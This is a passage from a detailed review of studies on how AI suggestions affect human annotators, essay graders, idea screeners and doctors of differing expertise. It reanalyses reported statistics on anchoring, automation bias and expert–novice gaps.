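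The same thing happens when researchers add a model's ratings to a human panel. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that adding one PaLM 2 rating lowered the experts' alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, while adding five raised it to 0.50, which they present as a benefit of using models as extra annotators. Much of that increase comes from agreement among PaLM 2's own ratings, which matched each other almost perfectly, at 0.98 or above, so the five together count as little more than one independent rater.

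Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that educational researchers relied too heavily on agreement between annotators even before AI began suggesting labels, since annotators who share a bias or lack subject knowledge can agree on shallow labels. They recommend checking labels against something outside the annotation process. For instance, valid scores for trainee tutors' written answers should predict the same trainees' results on multiple-choice questions about the same skill.

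Higher agreement is not evidence of lower quality either, since a suggestion may help annotators remember a rule they had forgotten or notice something they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues note that researchers who treat higher agreement as a good sign need grounds for thinking that the model interprets the categories better than people do. Those grounds are weakest for ambiguous texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models gave similar labels, but only 60% of the time where the models' labels diverged. An annotator who sees only one model's suggestion cannot tell whether other models would label the text similarly.

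### The case for suggestions on well-defined tasks

Some annotation tasks have answers that anyone with the right training can verify. For example, an annotator can check a suggested dose of 20 mg against the discharge summary. On such tasks, good suggestions should raise accuracy as well as agreement. He and colleagues' experiment supports this, since AI help during the task made the radiology trainees' simulated committees more accurate. Goel and colleagues' figures support it more weakly. Drafts preserved the experts' accuracy without raising it. The model alone did slightly better than the less skilled annotators, so they would have gained a little by accepting every suggestion, and perhaps more by correcting the obvious errors.

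Some evidence also suggests that drafts do not always anchor people. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists corrected a model's draft records of cancer pathology reports and agreed with a kappa of 0.844 across 41 fields. They then redid 196 cases without the draft. Their kappa differed by 0.015 on average and did not change in 72 of 93 comparisons. They may have remembered some of their earlier answers, and the test measured agreement rather than accuracy. Still, if the drafts had been producing most of the agreement, it should have dropped noticeably without them.

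These studies don't establish that experts resist suggestions and novices don't. The pathologists were experts doing a well-defined task, while Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers were novices doing a subjective one, so either expertise or the type of task could explain the result. Schroeder and colleagues raise the possibility that experts would anchor less, but they did not test any experts.

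### When AI has shaped the reference answers

How much a suggestion appears to help depends on where the reference answers came from. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) showed this with images rather than text in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public archive, once alone and once with an AI trained on that archive's labels. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the archive's labels. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the archive's labels or the AI's. They judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. When the students' answers on the other 27 were scored against the panel's grades, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI help, which was not significant in the main analysis.

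Most of the apparent benefit came from the indeterminate images, where the AI steered students towards the archive's way of settling unclear cases. The panel was not obviously closer to the truth, since its members' agreement on whether arthritis was present had a kappa of only 0.38. The gain on the 27 clear images was also not significant when scored against the archive's labels, so much of the difference came from dropping the unclear images. But when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the unclear ones as either healthy or arthritic, the gain was still not significant.

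Evaluation is more circular when annotators see a model's suggestions and researchers then use the resulting labels to grade that model. Schroeder and colleagues found that this raised models' scores even though the models had not improved. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, an open model, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

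Contaminated reference answers can also hide the expertise gap. In the earlier invented example, an expert and a novice judge 1,000 items, 150 of which the AI gets wrong. The expert gets 858 right and the novice 847. Suppose the reference contains the AI's wrong answer on 50 of those 150 items, each of the 50 has two possible answers, and both people follow the AI as often on these items as on its other errors. The expert loses credit for 22.5 correct judgements and gains it for 27.5 mistakes, for a score of 863. The novice loses 7.5 and gains 42.5, for a score of 882. The novice now appears to be the better rater only because he followed the AI more often on those 50 items.

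AI can also improve reference answers. Nahum and colleagues used an ensemble of language models to look for labelling errors in four published datasets, and estimated that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. Their experts rechecked items without seeing the original label or the models' label, which guards against anchoring. But they rechecked only items where the two labels differed, so an error stayed in the reference if the models had made the same one. Because each item had only two possible labels, every correction changed the reference to match the ensemble's answer, so rechecking could raise the ensemble's measured accuracy but not lower it.

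In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after committing to their own label, which is a partial safeguard. An expert then settled a subset of items chosen mainly for disagreements, so errors shared by the annotators and the model could again go uncorrected. Also rechecking a random sample of agreed items would show how common such errors are.

*Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car advertisements, used a model to screen annotators. The researchers removed two of the 44 annotator accounts because their labels agreed poorly with the model's, and replaced their 30 records with the model's labels. A manual review confirmed that both annotators had misread the task. The kappa between humans and the model rose only from 0.687 to 0.693. The same procedure, applied more aggressively, would remove any expert who often disagreed with the model for good reason.

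Some researchers keep labels made independently separate from those made with AI assistance. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, annotators first worked independently, then reconsidered the labels on which they disagreed with an AI judge after reading its rationale. The paper reports the later figures separately and warns readers not to treat them as independent agreement. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), professional assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, judged how relevant passages were to search queries. The study included fully manual labels, model labels edited by assessors, and unedited model labels. Keeping a fully manual set lets researchers measure how much the model has changed the reference labels, provided the assessors don't privately consult a chatbot.

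## Grading experiments that test experts and novices with the same AI aid

Two education experiments gave trained and untrained graders the same AI aid and also recorded how both groups did without it. In one, the researchers concluded that AI feedback had raised novices to expert level, from a comparison in which only the novices had help. In the other, laypeople with AI help outscored trained tutors, who had no measurable advantage over laypeople to begin with.

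### Trainee and experienced teachers grading essays

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, built an AI grader for English essays by Chinese high-school students, which teachers mark out of 20. They trained Llama 3, an open model that newer ones have long surpassed, on essays teachers had already marked. One part of the system predicted a score and gave a confidence figure, and another wrote an explanation.

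The novices were ten students with no grading experience at a teacher-training university in Beijing, and the experts were five experienced high-school English teachers. Everyone graded the same 50 essays alone, then saw the AI's score, confidence and explanation for each essay and could revise their scores. The figures below are the average quadratic weighted kappa between each grader's scores and the reference scores.

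| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.526 | 0.661 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| Gap | 0.186 | 0.112 |

The AI alone scored 0.730 on these essays.

Xiao and colleagues base their claim about expert level on a comparison of trainees who had AI help with teachers who did not. The trainees scored 0.051 lower, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). With only 15 graders, that says little. The paper reports a t value of −1.157 for this comparison, and since a t value is a difference divided by its standard error, the range of plausible differences follows directly:

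Standard error = 0.0508 / 1.1566 = 0.044

95% interval = −0.051 ± 2.16 × 0.044 = −0.15 to +0.04

The confidence interval uses a multiplier of 2.16 instead of the usual 1.96 because the sample is small. Trainees with AI could have been slightly better than unaided teachers, or worse by up to 0.15, which is most of the gap between the two groups before either had help. An equivalence test would pass only with a margin of at least about 0.13, roughly 70% of that gap.

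Even a convincing tie would have left out the teachers' results with AI, which were 0.11 higher in kappa than the assisted trainees'. The paper's table of tests omits this comparison but contains enough information to make it. Each test's t value, difference in means and group sizes determine the average variance of the two sets of scores it compares. The four published tests cover overlapping pairs of the four sets, so they give four equations for four unknown variances. Solving them gives standard deviations for the graders' kappas of about 0.12 for trainees alone, 0.09 for trainees with AI, 0.06 for teachers alone and 0.05 for teachers with AI.

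These give a standard error of 0.043 for the gap between assisted teachers and assisted trainees, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.20 and a p-value of about 0.02. So experienced teachers probably remained better graders when both groups had the same help. The calculation assumes ordinary t-tests with pooled variances, which is consistent with the published p-values. It also treats the 50 essays as fixed, so it accounts for chance variation in which graders took part but not in which essays they read.

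The gap shrank from 0.19 to 0.11. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this was more than chance, because that depends on how consistently individual graders improved. The p-values suggest that Xiao and colleagues tested each group's improvement as if different people had produced the "before" and "after" scores. A paired test would usually be more sensitive, so the evidence for the teachers' gain of 0.06, which the paper reports as not significant (p = 0.13), may be stronger than that p-value suggests.

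The trainees improved a great deal with the AI but still scored 0.07 lower than if they had entered its marks unchanged. The 95% interval for their average, calculated from the standard deviations above, runs from 0.60 to 0.72, just below the AI's 0.73. The teachers averaged 0.77, higher than both the AI's score and their own unaided score, which Xiao and colleagues present as complementarity. But with five teachers, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.84, so the evidence that they beat the AI is weak.

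The teachers may have improved on the AI's grading mostly in the harder essays. Where the system's confidence was below 0.2, the module that graded such essays had a kappa of 0.55. The trainees barely improved on that, at 0.57, while the teachers reached 0.68. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 essays. The teachers rated the confidence scores as the most helpful part of the aid, at 4.8 out of 5, and said the scores alerted them to essays that needed a closer look.

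### What a second look might have done by itself

Everyone graded alone first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of grading the essays a second time. By the time the trainees revised their scores, they had read 50 essays on one topic and would have had a much better idea of what a strong answer looked like. Some might have improved without any AI. Experienced teachers had less to learn from the first round, so if the trainees did improve this way, the study overstates how far the AI narrowed the gap.

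Committing to their own scores before seeing the AI's could also have held the trainees back. They might otherwise have ended up closer to 0.73. A group that regraded the essays without AI would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of the AI.

*EduPanel*, in which experts scored teaching videos before and after seeing an AI's scores, acknowledges the same weakness. Where the researchers had left the AI's scores unaltered, the twelve experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores. The paper calls this an association because nobody rescored the videos without AI. The improvement of 0.14 points shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 when measured against reference scores that the AI had not influenced.

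In the essay study, the reference scores came from experienced English teachers who had marked the essays as part of final exams. Xiao and colleagues did not know how many teachers had done the marking or how well they agreed, so it is hard to say how close a kappa of 0.77 comes to the best possible. The AI had learned from other essays in the same collection, so some of what it passed on to the trainees may have been local marking habits that experienced teachers would already have known. This helps if the aim is to mark in line with existing practice, but it is a narrower achievement than teaching someone to recognise good writing.

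Xiao and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot. They list two open questions: when people correct their own errors after AI feedback, and when bad feedback misleads them. Average kappas are not enough to answer either question because they combine essays the AI graded well with those it graded badly.

### Tutors and laypeople judging praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made that separation in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople from the online research platform Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They counted praise as effective if it was sincere, was specific, and credited the student's effort instead of ability, so "good job" alone did not qualify. Everyone first completed a training module with guidelines and examples. Two senior tutors set the reference answers, agreeing with a kappa of 0.76, and a learning scientist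 settled their disagreements.

Each person judged 20 responses under each of five displays:

- the response with no AI advice
- the response with GPT-4's label, "correct" or "incorrect"
- the label with a written explanation
- the label with the relevant words highlighted
- the label with both

The version of GPT-4 they used was right on 88% of the full collection, but the researchers chose items so that its advice was right on exactly 16 of the 20 in each display. They also made sure the first five pieces of advice were always right, so that early errors wouldn't destroy people's confidence in GPT-4. That may have encouraged people to trust its later wrong advice.

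The table shows the percentage of correct judgements. The "with AI" columns average the four displays that included advice. The "alone" columns split the items the same way, but nobody saw the advice for these judgements.

| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Laypeople alone | Laypeople with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 69.6 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| Items the AI got right | 74.9 | 81.9 | 77.7 | 89.2 |
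| Items the AI got wrong | 48.4 | 30.5 | 46.4 | 20.4 |

With AI, laypeople scored about four points higher than tutors overall. The difference was significant when the display highlighted words, with or without an explanation, but not when it showed the label alone or with an explanation. Both groups scored below the AI's 80%, so neither achieved complementarity.

The laypeople scored higher because they accepted more of the AI's correct advice. Out of every 100 items, they got about six more right than the tutors among those the AI got right, and two fewer among those it got wrong. Chen and colleagues report error rates of 74% for laypeople and 66% for tutors on items the AI got wrong. Those averages include the display with no advice, and without it the rates are about 80% and 70%. The tutors therefore had a higher correction rate (30% against 20%) but a lower total score. If neither group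 changed its behavior, the tutors would have scored higher only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

Comparing the tutors' scores with and without advice suggests that their higher correction rate is not a sign of knowledge. Based on the unaided results, a tutor would have disagreed with the AI on about 30 of every 100 items, and the AI would have been right on 20 of those. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI supports, the change in the tutors' scores implies that they accepted about 28% of the advice that would have corrected them and 37% of the advice that would have misled them. For laypeople, the figures are 52% and 56%.

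These estimates are rough because Chen and colleagues did not record what people thought before they saw the advice, but neither group appears to have been more likely to accept good advice than bad. The tutors kept more of their correct answers when the AI was wrong because they changed fewer answers overall, and someone who ignored the AI completely would have had an even higher correction rate.

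On the items the AI got wrong, unaided experts and novices were both about as accurate as a coin toss. The AI mostly erred on responses that people also found hard, so neither group knew much that would help them catch its errors.

### Whether the tutors were experts

The tutors count as expert evaluators in that they had professional training, but it gave them no visible advantage on this task. Without AI, they scored 1.8 points lower than the laypeople, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 2.9 points higher. Since 13 of every 20 responses were effective praise, a person who answered "correct" every time would have scored 65%, not far below either group.

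The tutors were also young, averaging 22 with none over 29. The laypeople averaged 39 and included people in their seventies. Some of the older participants may have had years of experience managing staff or raising children, which is relevant to judging praise. Prolific participants may also be more used to making quick judgements online. The training module may have removed any advantage the tutors would have had over people who had never thought about the subject.

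If experts do no better than novices without AI, an experiment can't show that AI closes a gap between them. The data are clearer on how people with professional training respond to advice. In three of the four displays with AI, the tutors followed its errors significantly less often than the novices did and rejected its correct advice significantly more often.

The exception was the label with a written explanation. When the AI was wrong, tutors given this aid were also wrong 75% of the time and laypeople 80%, which was not a significant difference. The groups' error rates were also similar when the AI was right. Across both groups, written explanations made people less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice, so accuracy hardly changed. Highlighting had no significant effect on either tendency. Explanations also took time to read, and tutors averaged ten seconds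 per judgement with one, compared with six for the label alone.

In this experiment, the evidence that AI raised laypeople's accuracy more than tutors' is weaker than the evidence that laypeople follow the AI more. Accuracy rose by about four points for laypeople and two for tutors, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.34). However, the test treated each participant's five scores as if they came from different people, which is not the most sensitive way to detect a difference in how people changed.

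### When experts reject good advice

The tutors' behaviour fits a common view that experts rely on AI too little and novices too much. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews earlier research that supports this view, including a finding that professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

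Rejecting advice is a mistake only if the advice is likely to be better than one's own answer. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the expert is right 69% of the time, so she should usually keep her answer even though this means rejecting some good advice. By contrast, when the tutors disagreed with the AI, it was right about two times in three, so unless they could tell when it was wrong, they would have done best to accept its answer every time.

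Counts of rejected advice can mislead for a similar reason. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that expert players in a question-answering contest failed to use good AI help on 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them on 1.7%. The paper describes this as imperfect but sophisticated calibration, with more under-reliance than over-reliance. But an AI that is usually right gives people many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, so a difference in totals need not reflect a special reluctance to listen. It is fairer to compare the share of good advice people reject with the share of bad advice they accept, as in the estimates for the tutors above.

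Experts do not always resist AI suggestions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers, who averaged about 20 years' experience, a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggested mark came from either an AI system or a colleague.

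When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested it and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague. When the suggested mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers who saw the AI as more capable tended to give final marks closer to 5 after a harsh suggestion, but they were asked about its ability only after grading, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

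Years of teaching made no significant difference to how teachers responded to the AI label. The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlapped with those for their counterparts. The experiment had no novices and no teachers who graded without a suggestion, so it can't measure an expertise gap. It does make it hard to argue that experience generally protects people from bad AI advice, since many experienced teachers only partly corrected a visible error. They did the same with a colleague's mark, which suggests that much of the problem was seeing a suggested number rather than trusting AI.

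The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues also contradicts a simple rule, since the people who did best unaided were not systematically more or less willing to take advice. Studies may disagree partly because they define experts differently. A person can have a professional identity to defend without being especially accurate, like Chen and colleagues' tutors, or be accurate without any professional standing.

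### A larger experiment, on screening ideas

Experiments that observe experts and novices both with and without the same aid are still rare outside medicine, where researchers have more often compared doctors of different seniority. Some newer studies include all these groups but don't measure how well people judge work. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) randomly assigned experienced and inexperienced readers of poetry to read with or without AI interpretations, then graded the interpretations the readers wrote themselves.

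The closest large addition is a field experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). It was conducted with MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose, and used 48 real entries to a health equity competition. The 72 experts were staff, reviewers and others connected to the programme, so they knew this kind of competition but were not necessarily experts in health. The 156 non-experts were students and recent graduates, mostly from business courses.

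Screeners decided whether each entry should go through to the next round. Some criteria were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and others were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Screeners worked without AI recommendations, with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of the three conditions in random order, which avoids the main weakness of the essay experiment. They had two and a half minutes per entry, timed by a countdown.

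Screeners agreed with GPT-4's recommendation 54% of the time when they couldn't see it, 73% when they saw it alone and 75% when they also saw its rationale. Agreement rose most when the criteria were subjective. Without advice, screeners agreed with only 24% of the rejections that GPT-4 based on such criteria. They were 20 percentage points more likely to reject these entries when they saw the recommendation alone, and 32 points more likely when they also saw the rationale.

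AI changed experts' decisions about as much as students'. Lane and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups overall, or for rejections on either kind of criterion. They did find one for approvals, where a favourable rationale persuaded mainly the non-experts. A null result among 72 experts does not rule out a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that experts generally resist AI advice, even on questions of taste and judgement, where they had most reason to trust themselves.

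It is harder to say whether the advice improved decisions, because the team's accounts differ. In a supplementary analysis, Lane and colleagues found that screeners with bare recommendations chose entries that outside judges rated higher than those chosen by either of the other groups. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the same team's conference paper, reports that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without it. A more recent abstract, which the research group TECHNIS published for a November 2026 seminar, reports that bare recommendations improved decisions but rationales did not, because they led people to reject too many good entries.

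According to all three accounts, people followed the AI more when it gave written rationales than when it gave bare recommendations, but their decisions were no better. Chen and colleagues' explanations had much the same effect on a very different task. But the quality results pool experts with students, so an organisation choosing between the two still cannot tell which group picks better entries with the same AI.

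## Medical studies that vary the reader's experience

In a reader study, doctors interpret the same scans or case descriptions under different conditions. Researchers can often check the diagnoses against a biopsy or the patient's later history instead of other raters' opinions. They can also compare doctors at several career stages and deliberately make the AI's advice wrong. The juniors in these studies are nearly all doctors, so they are novices only relative to their seniors.

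### Advice that researchers made wrong

This method is older than modern AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), early studies of software that marks suspicious spots on scans found that wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. In a later experiment, Gaube and colleagues used only human-written advice but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label.

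Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

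| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The most and least experienced groups differed in accuracy by 2.6 points when the suggestions were correct and by 25.7 points when they were wrong. The accuracy formula gives an overall gap of 9.5 points when 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the 40 test mammograms. The gap would be 3.8 points if only 5% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way. Experience helped only partly, since even the very experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

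Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with correct and wrong suggestions, but not unaided readings, so their figures don't show how much the groups would have differed on those 12 mammograms without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from AI, not to a tool in clinical use.

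In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers at three levels of experience examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI annotations, some of which marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Without the annotations, the inexperienced group and the very experienced group each rated these harmless scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false annotations, the very experienced group still did so in 19 readings, but the inexperienced group did so in only 7. An unaided test would therefore have missed the 40-percentage-point difference that appeared when the AI was wrong. However, each group had only three readers, so one suggestible person could account for much of that difference.

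Wrong advice also misled experienced doctors in a much larger study of skin cancer. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) had 302 people, mostly dermatologists, dermatology trainees and general practitioners, sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with AI help. For 155 of them, the researchers also altered the AI's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. This changed the median effect of AI help from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3, and every experience group was susceptible.

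### Gains when the advice is mostly right

In Tschandl and colleagues' study, participants' accuracy improved from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's unaltered probability for each diagnosis. It did not improve when they saw only the overall probability of cancer, or similar images with known diagnoses.

The least experienced people gained the most on average, but experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gains (a correlation of −0.18). Experts gained 13.4 points on diagnoses they were unsure about and nothing on those they were confident about. Speed of answering was the measure of confidence. The least experienced people tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were confident.

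Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, compared answers from 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians. Each doctor named up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, then saw an AI's suggestion, which they could put first, add to their list or ignore. Some had a real system that was right 47% of the time, and others had a simulated one that was right 84% of the time.

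With the real system, specialists put the correct diagnosis first 36% of the time, up from 27%, and generalists did so 22% of the time, up from 13%. The gap stayed at 14 points, although the relative improvement was larger for generalists (69%) than for specialists (33%). The gap in how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list shrank from 20 points to 13. With the simulated system, generalists put the correct diagnosis first more often than unaided specialists did, by four points.

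Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 1.2 points in both groups. Few of the doctors' leading diagnoses were correct to begin with, and the doctors could add a suggestion to their list without changing their first choice. They also learned the correct answer after each image, which may have made them more cautious. Button layout had a larger effect than the wrong suggestions. Accuracy after AI help was 12 points lower for specialists and seven points lower for generalists when the option to put the AI's suggestion first came last on the screen.

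Without help, generalists and specialists were both about four points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The real system was about equally accurate on all skin tones, but it widened this difference by five points among generalists and had no significant effect on it among specialists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin. If so, an assistant that is equally good on every kind of item can still help novices least with the items they know least about.

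Pooled results also show that AI helps less specialised doctors more. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* combined 12 studies and found the largest improvements among non-dermatologists and the smallest among dermatologists. A review of reviews, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, reports that AI help raised the share of cancers caught from 64.6% to 92.5% for generalists and from 84.2% to 86.3% for expert dermatologists. The generalists also raised more false alarms, as their accuracy on harmless lesions fell by 6.3%, while the experts' accuracy held steady or improved. Some of the generalists' gain may therefore come from a greater readiness to call a lesion cancer.

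### Trials with language models

Several newer trials gave doctors a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 26 senior physicians and 24 residents (doctors in specialist training). The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient management but took longer.

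*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half saw unaltered ChatGPT advice on six cases, and half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The second group scored 14 points lower after adjustment. If performance on the other three cases was unaffected, the drop on the altered ones was about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The main result combines doctors of all ranks, so it doesn't show whether seniority helped.

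In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked ten early-stage and ten advanced radiology residents to recommend what to do next in 15 written breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in about half the cases each resident saw. The early-stage residents chose correctly 77.3% of the time with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. The advanced residents chose correctly 90.7% and 89.3% of the time, respectively.

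The cancer cases show that correct advice can hide a lack of knowledge. When the estimates were correct, early-stage residents got 23 of 25 decisions right and advanced residents got 22. When the estimates were wrong, the early-stage residents got 12 right and the advanced residents got 24.

These advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. This may be because they read written findings instead of interpreting images, and because an AI that is wrong half the time is easier to distrust. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents. A language model wrote the cases and two radiologists set the correct answers by consensus, so this trial lacked the independent reference that makes many medical studies useful.

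Other trials relied on the models' own errors. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 27 mid-ranking and 15 senior orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 rare diseases, then saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose first choice was right for 36 of the 40. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-ranking doctors and from 58.7% to 83.3% among seniors. The test of whether the two groups benefited differently was inconclusive (p = 0.10).

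Seniors made fewer wrong initial diagnoses than mid-ranking doctors but corrected a larger share of them, 60% (148 of 248) compared with 46% (287 of 624). Seniors may have been better at recognising the right diagnosis once they saw it. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, but Claude's first choice was wrong only four times, so they had little opportunity to do so. The doctors repeated the same cases on the same day, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look, as in the essay-grading experiment.

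Citations can make even experienced doctors accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. The physicians answered medical questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% overall and improved at every level of experience.

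When a doctor was right and the assistant wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no cited passage supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease without containing the evidence that settles the question. They did not vary the citations experimentally, so some doctors may have seen support in a passage because they already doubted their own answer.

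The table below compares the studies that give figures for each group. Each gap is the more experienced or specialised group's score minus the other group's, in percentage points. "Mixed advice" includes the AI's errors, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study and measure | Unaided | Mixed advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct category | – | – | 2.6 | 25.7 |
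| Aneurysm study: harmless scans rated unremarkable | 0 | – | – | 40.0 |
| Groh and colleagues: leading diagnosis | 14 | 14 | – | – |
| Groh and colleagues: any listed diagnosis | 20 | 13 | – | – |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: management decision | – | – | 13.4 | 44.0 |
| Li and colleagues: diagnosis | 16.4 | 14.5 | – | – |

The one language-model trial here that tested the older finding that wrong advice hurts juniors most also found this, but it had only 20 trainees, which is a small sample to generalize from. The finding that juniors gain most from good advice looks less secure. Li and colleagues found similar gains in both groups, and the most striking result in *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* is again a comparison of juniors who had assistance with seniors who didn't. Residents with a language model had the right brain tumour diagnosis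 among their top three 81.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for board-certified radiologists without one.

### Why experience predicts gains in some studies and not in others

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited from AI. In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI. The researchers measured error as the distance between each estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI varied widely between radiologists. After a correction for noise, AI reduced average error by 0.47 points in the half who benefited more and increased it by 0.36 points in the other half.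 Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists with up to 50 years' experience, also found no significant difference in improvement between early-career and established doctors. The AI raised accuracy by only one or two points overall, so there was little improvement that could vary with experience.

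One reason for the conflict is that novices have more room to improve. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and two people adopt its answers on a random half of the items. Someone who is right 50% of the time without the AI rises to 65%, and someone who is right 70% of the time rises to 75%. The novice gains 15 points and the expert five, although neither judged when to trust the AI. This effect is largest when the groups start far apart and the AI is much better than the novices. The gap between generalists and dermatologists on skin disease is usually wider than the gap between qualified radiologists with different lengths of service on chest X-rays.

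Some of AI's apparent advantages for weaker readers are statistical artefacts. If two radiologists are equally skilled but one has an unlucky day, the unlucky one will probably score better on a second reading, with or without AI. A researcher who ranks readers by their first score and measures improvement from that same score will conclude that the weakest gained most. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false relationship between skill and benefit. The artefact does not explain results from studies that group readers by job or years of practice, such as those of Tschandl and colleagues.

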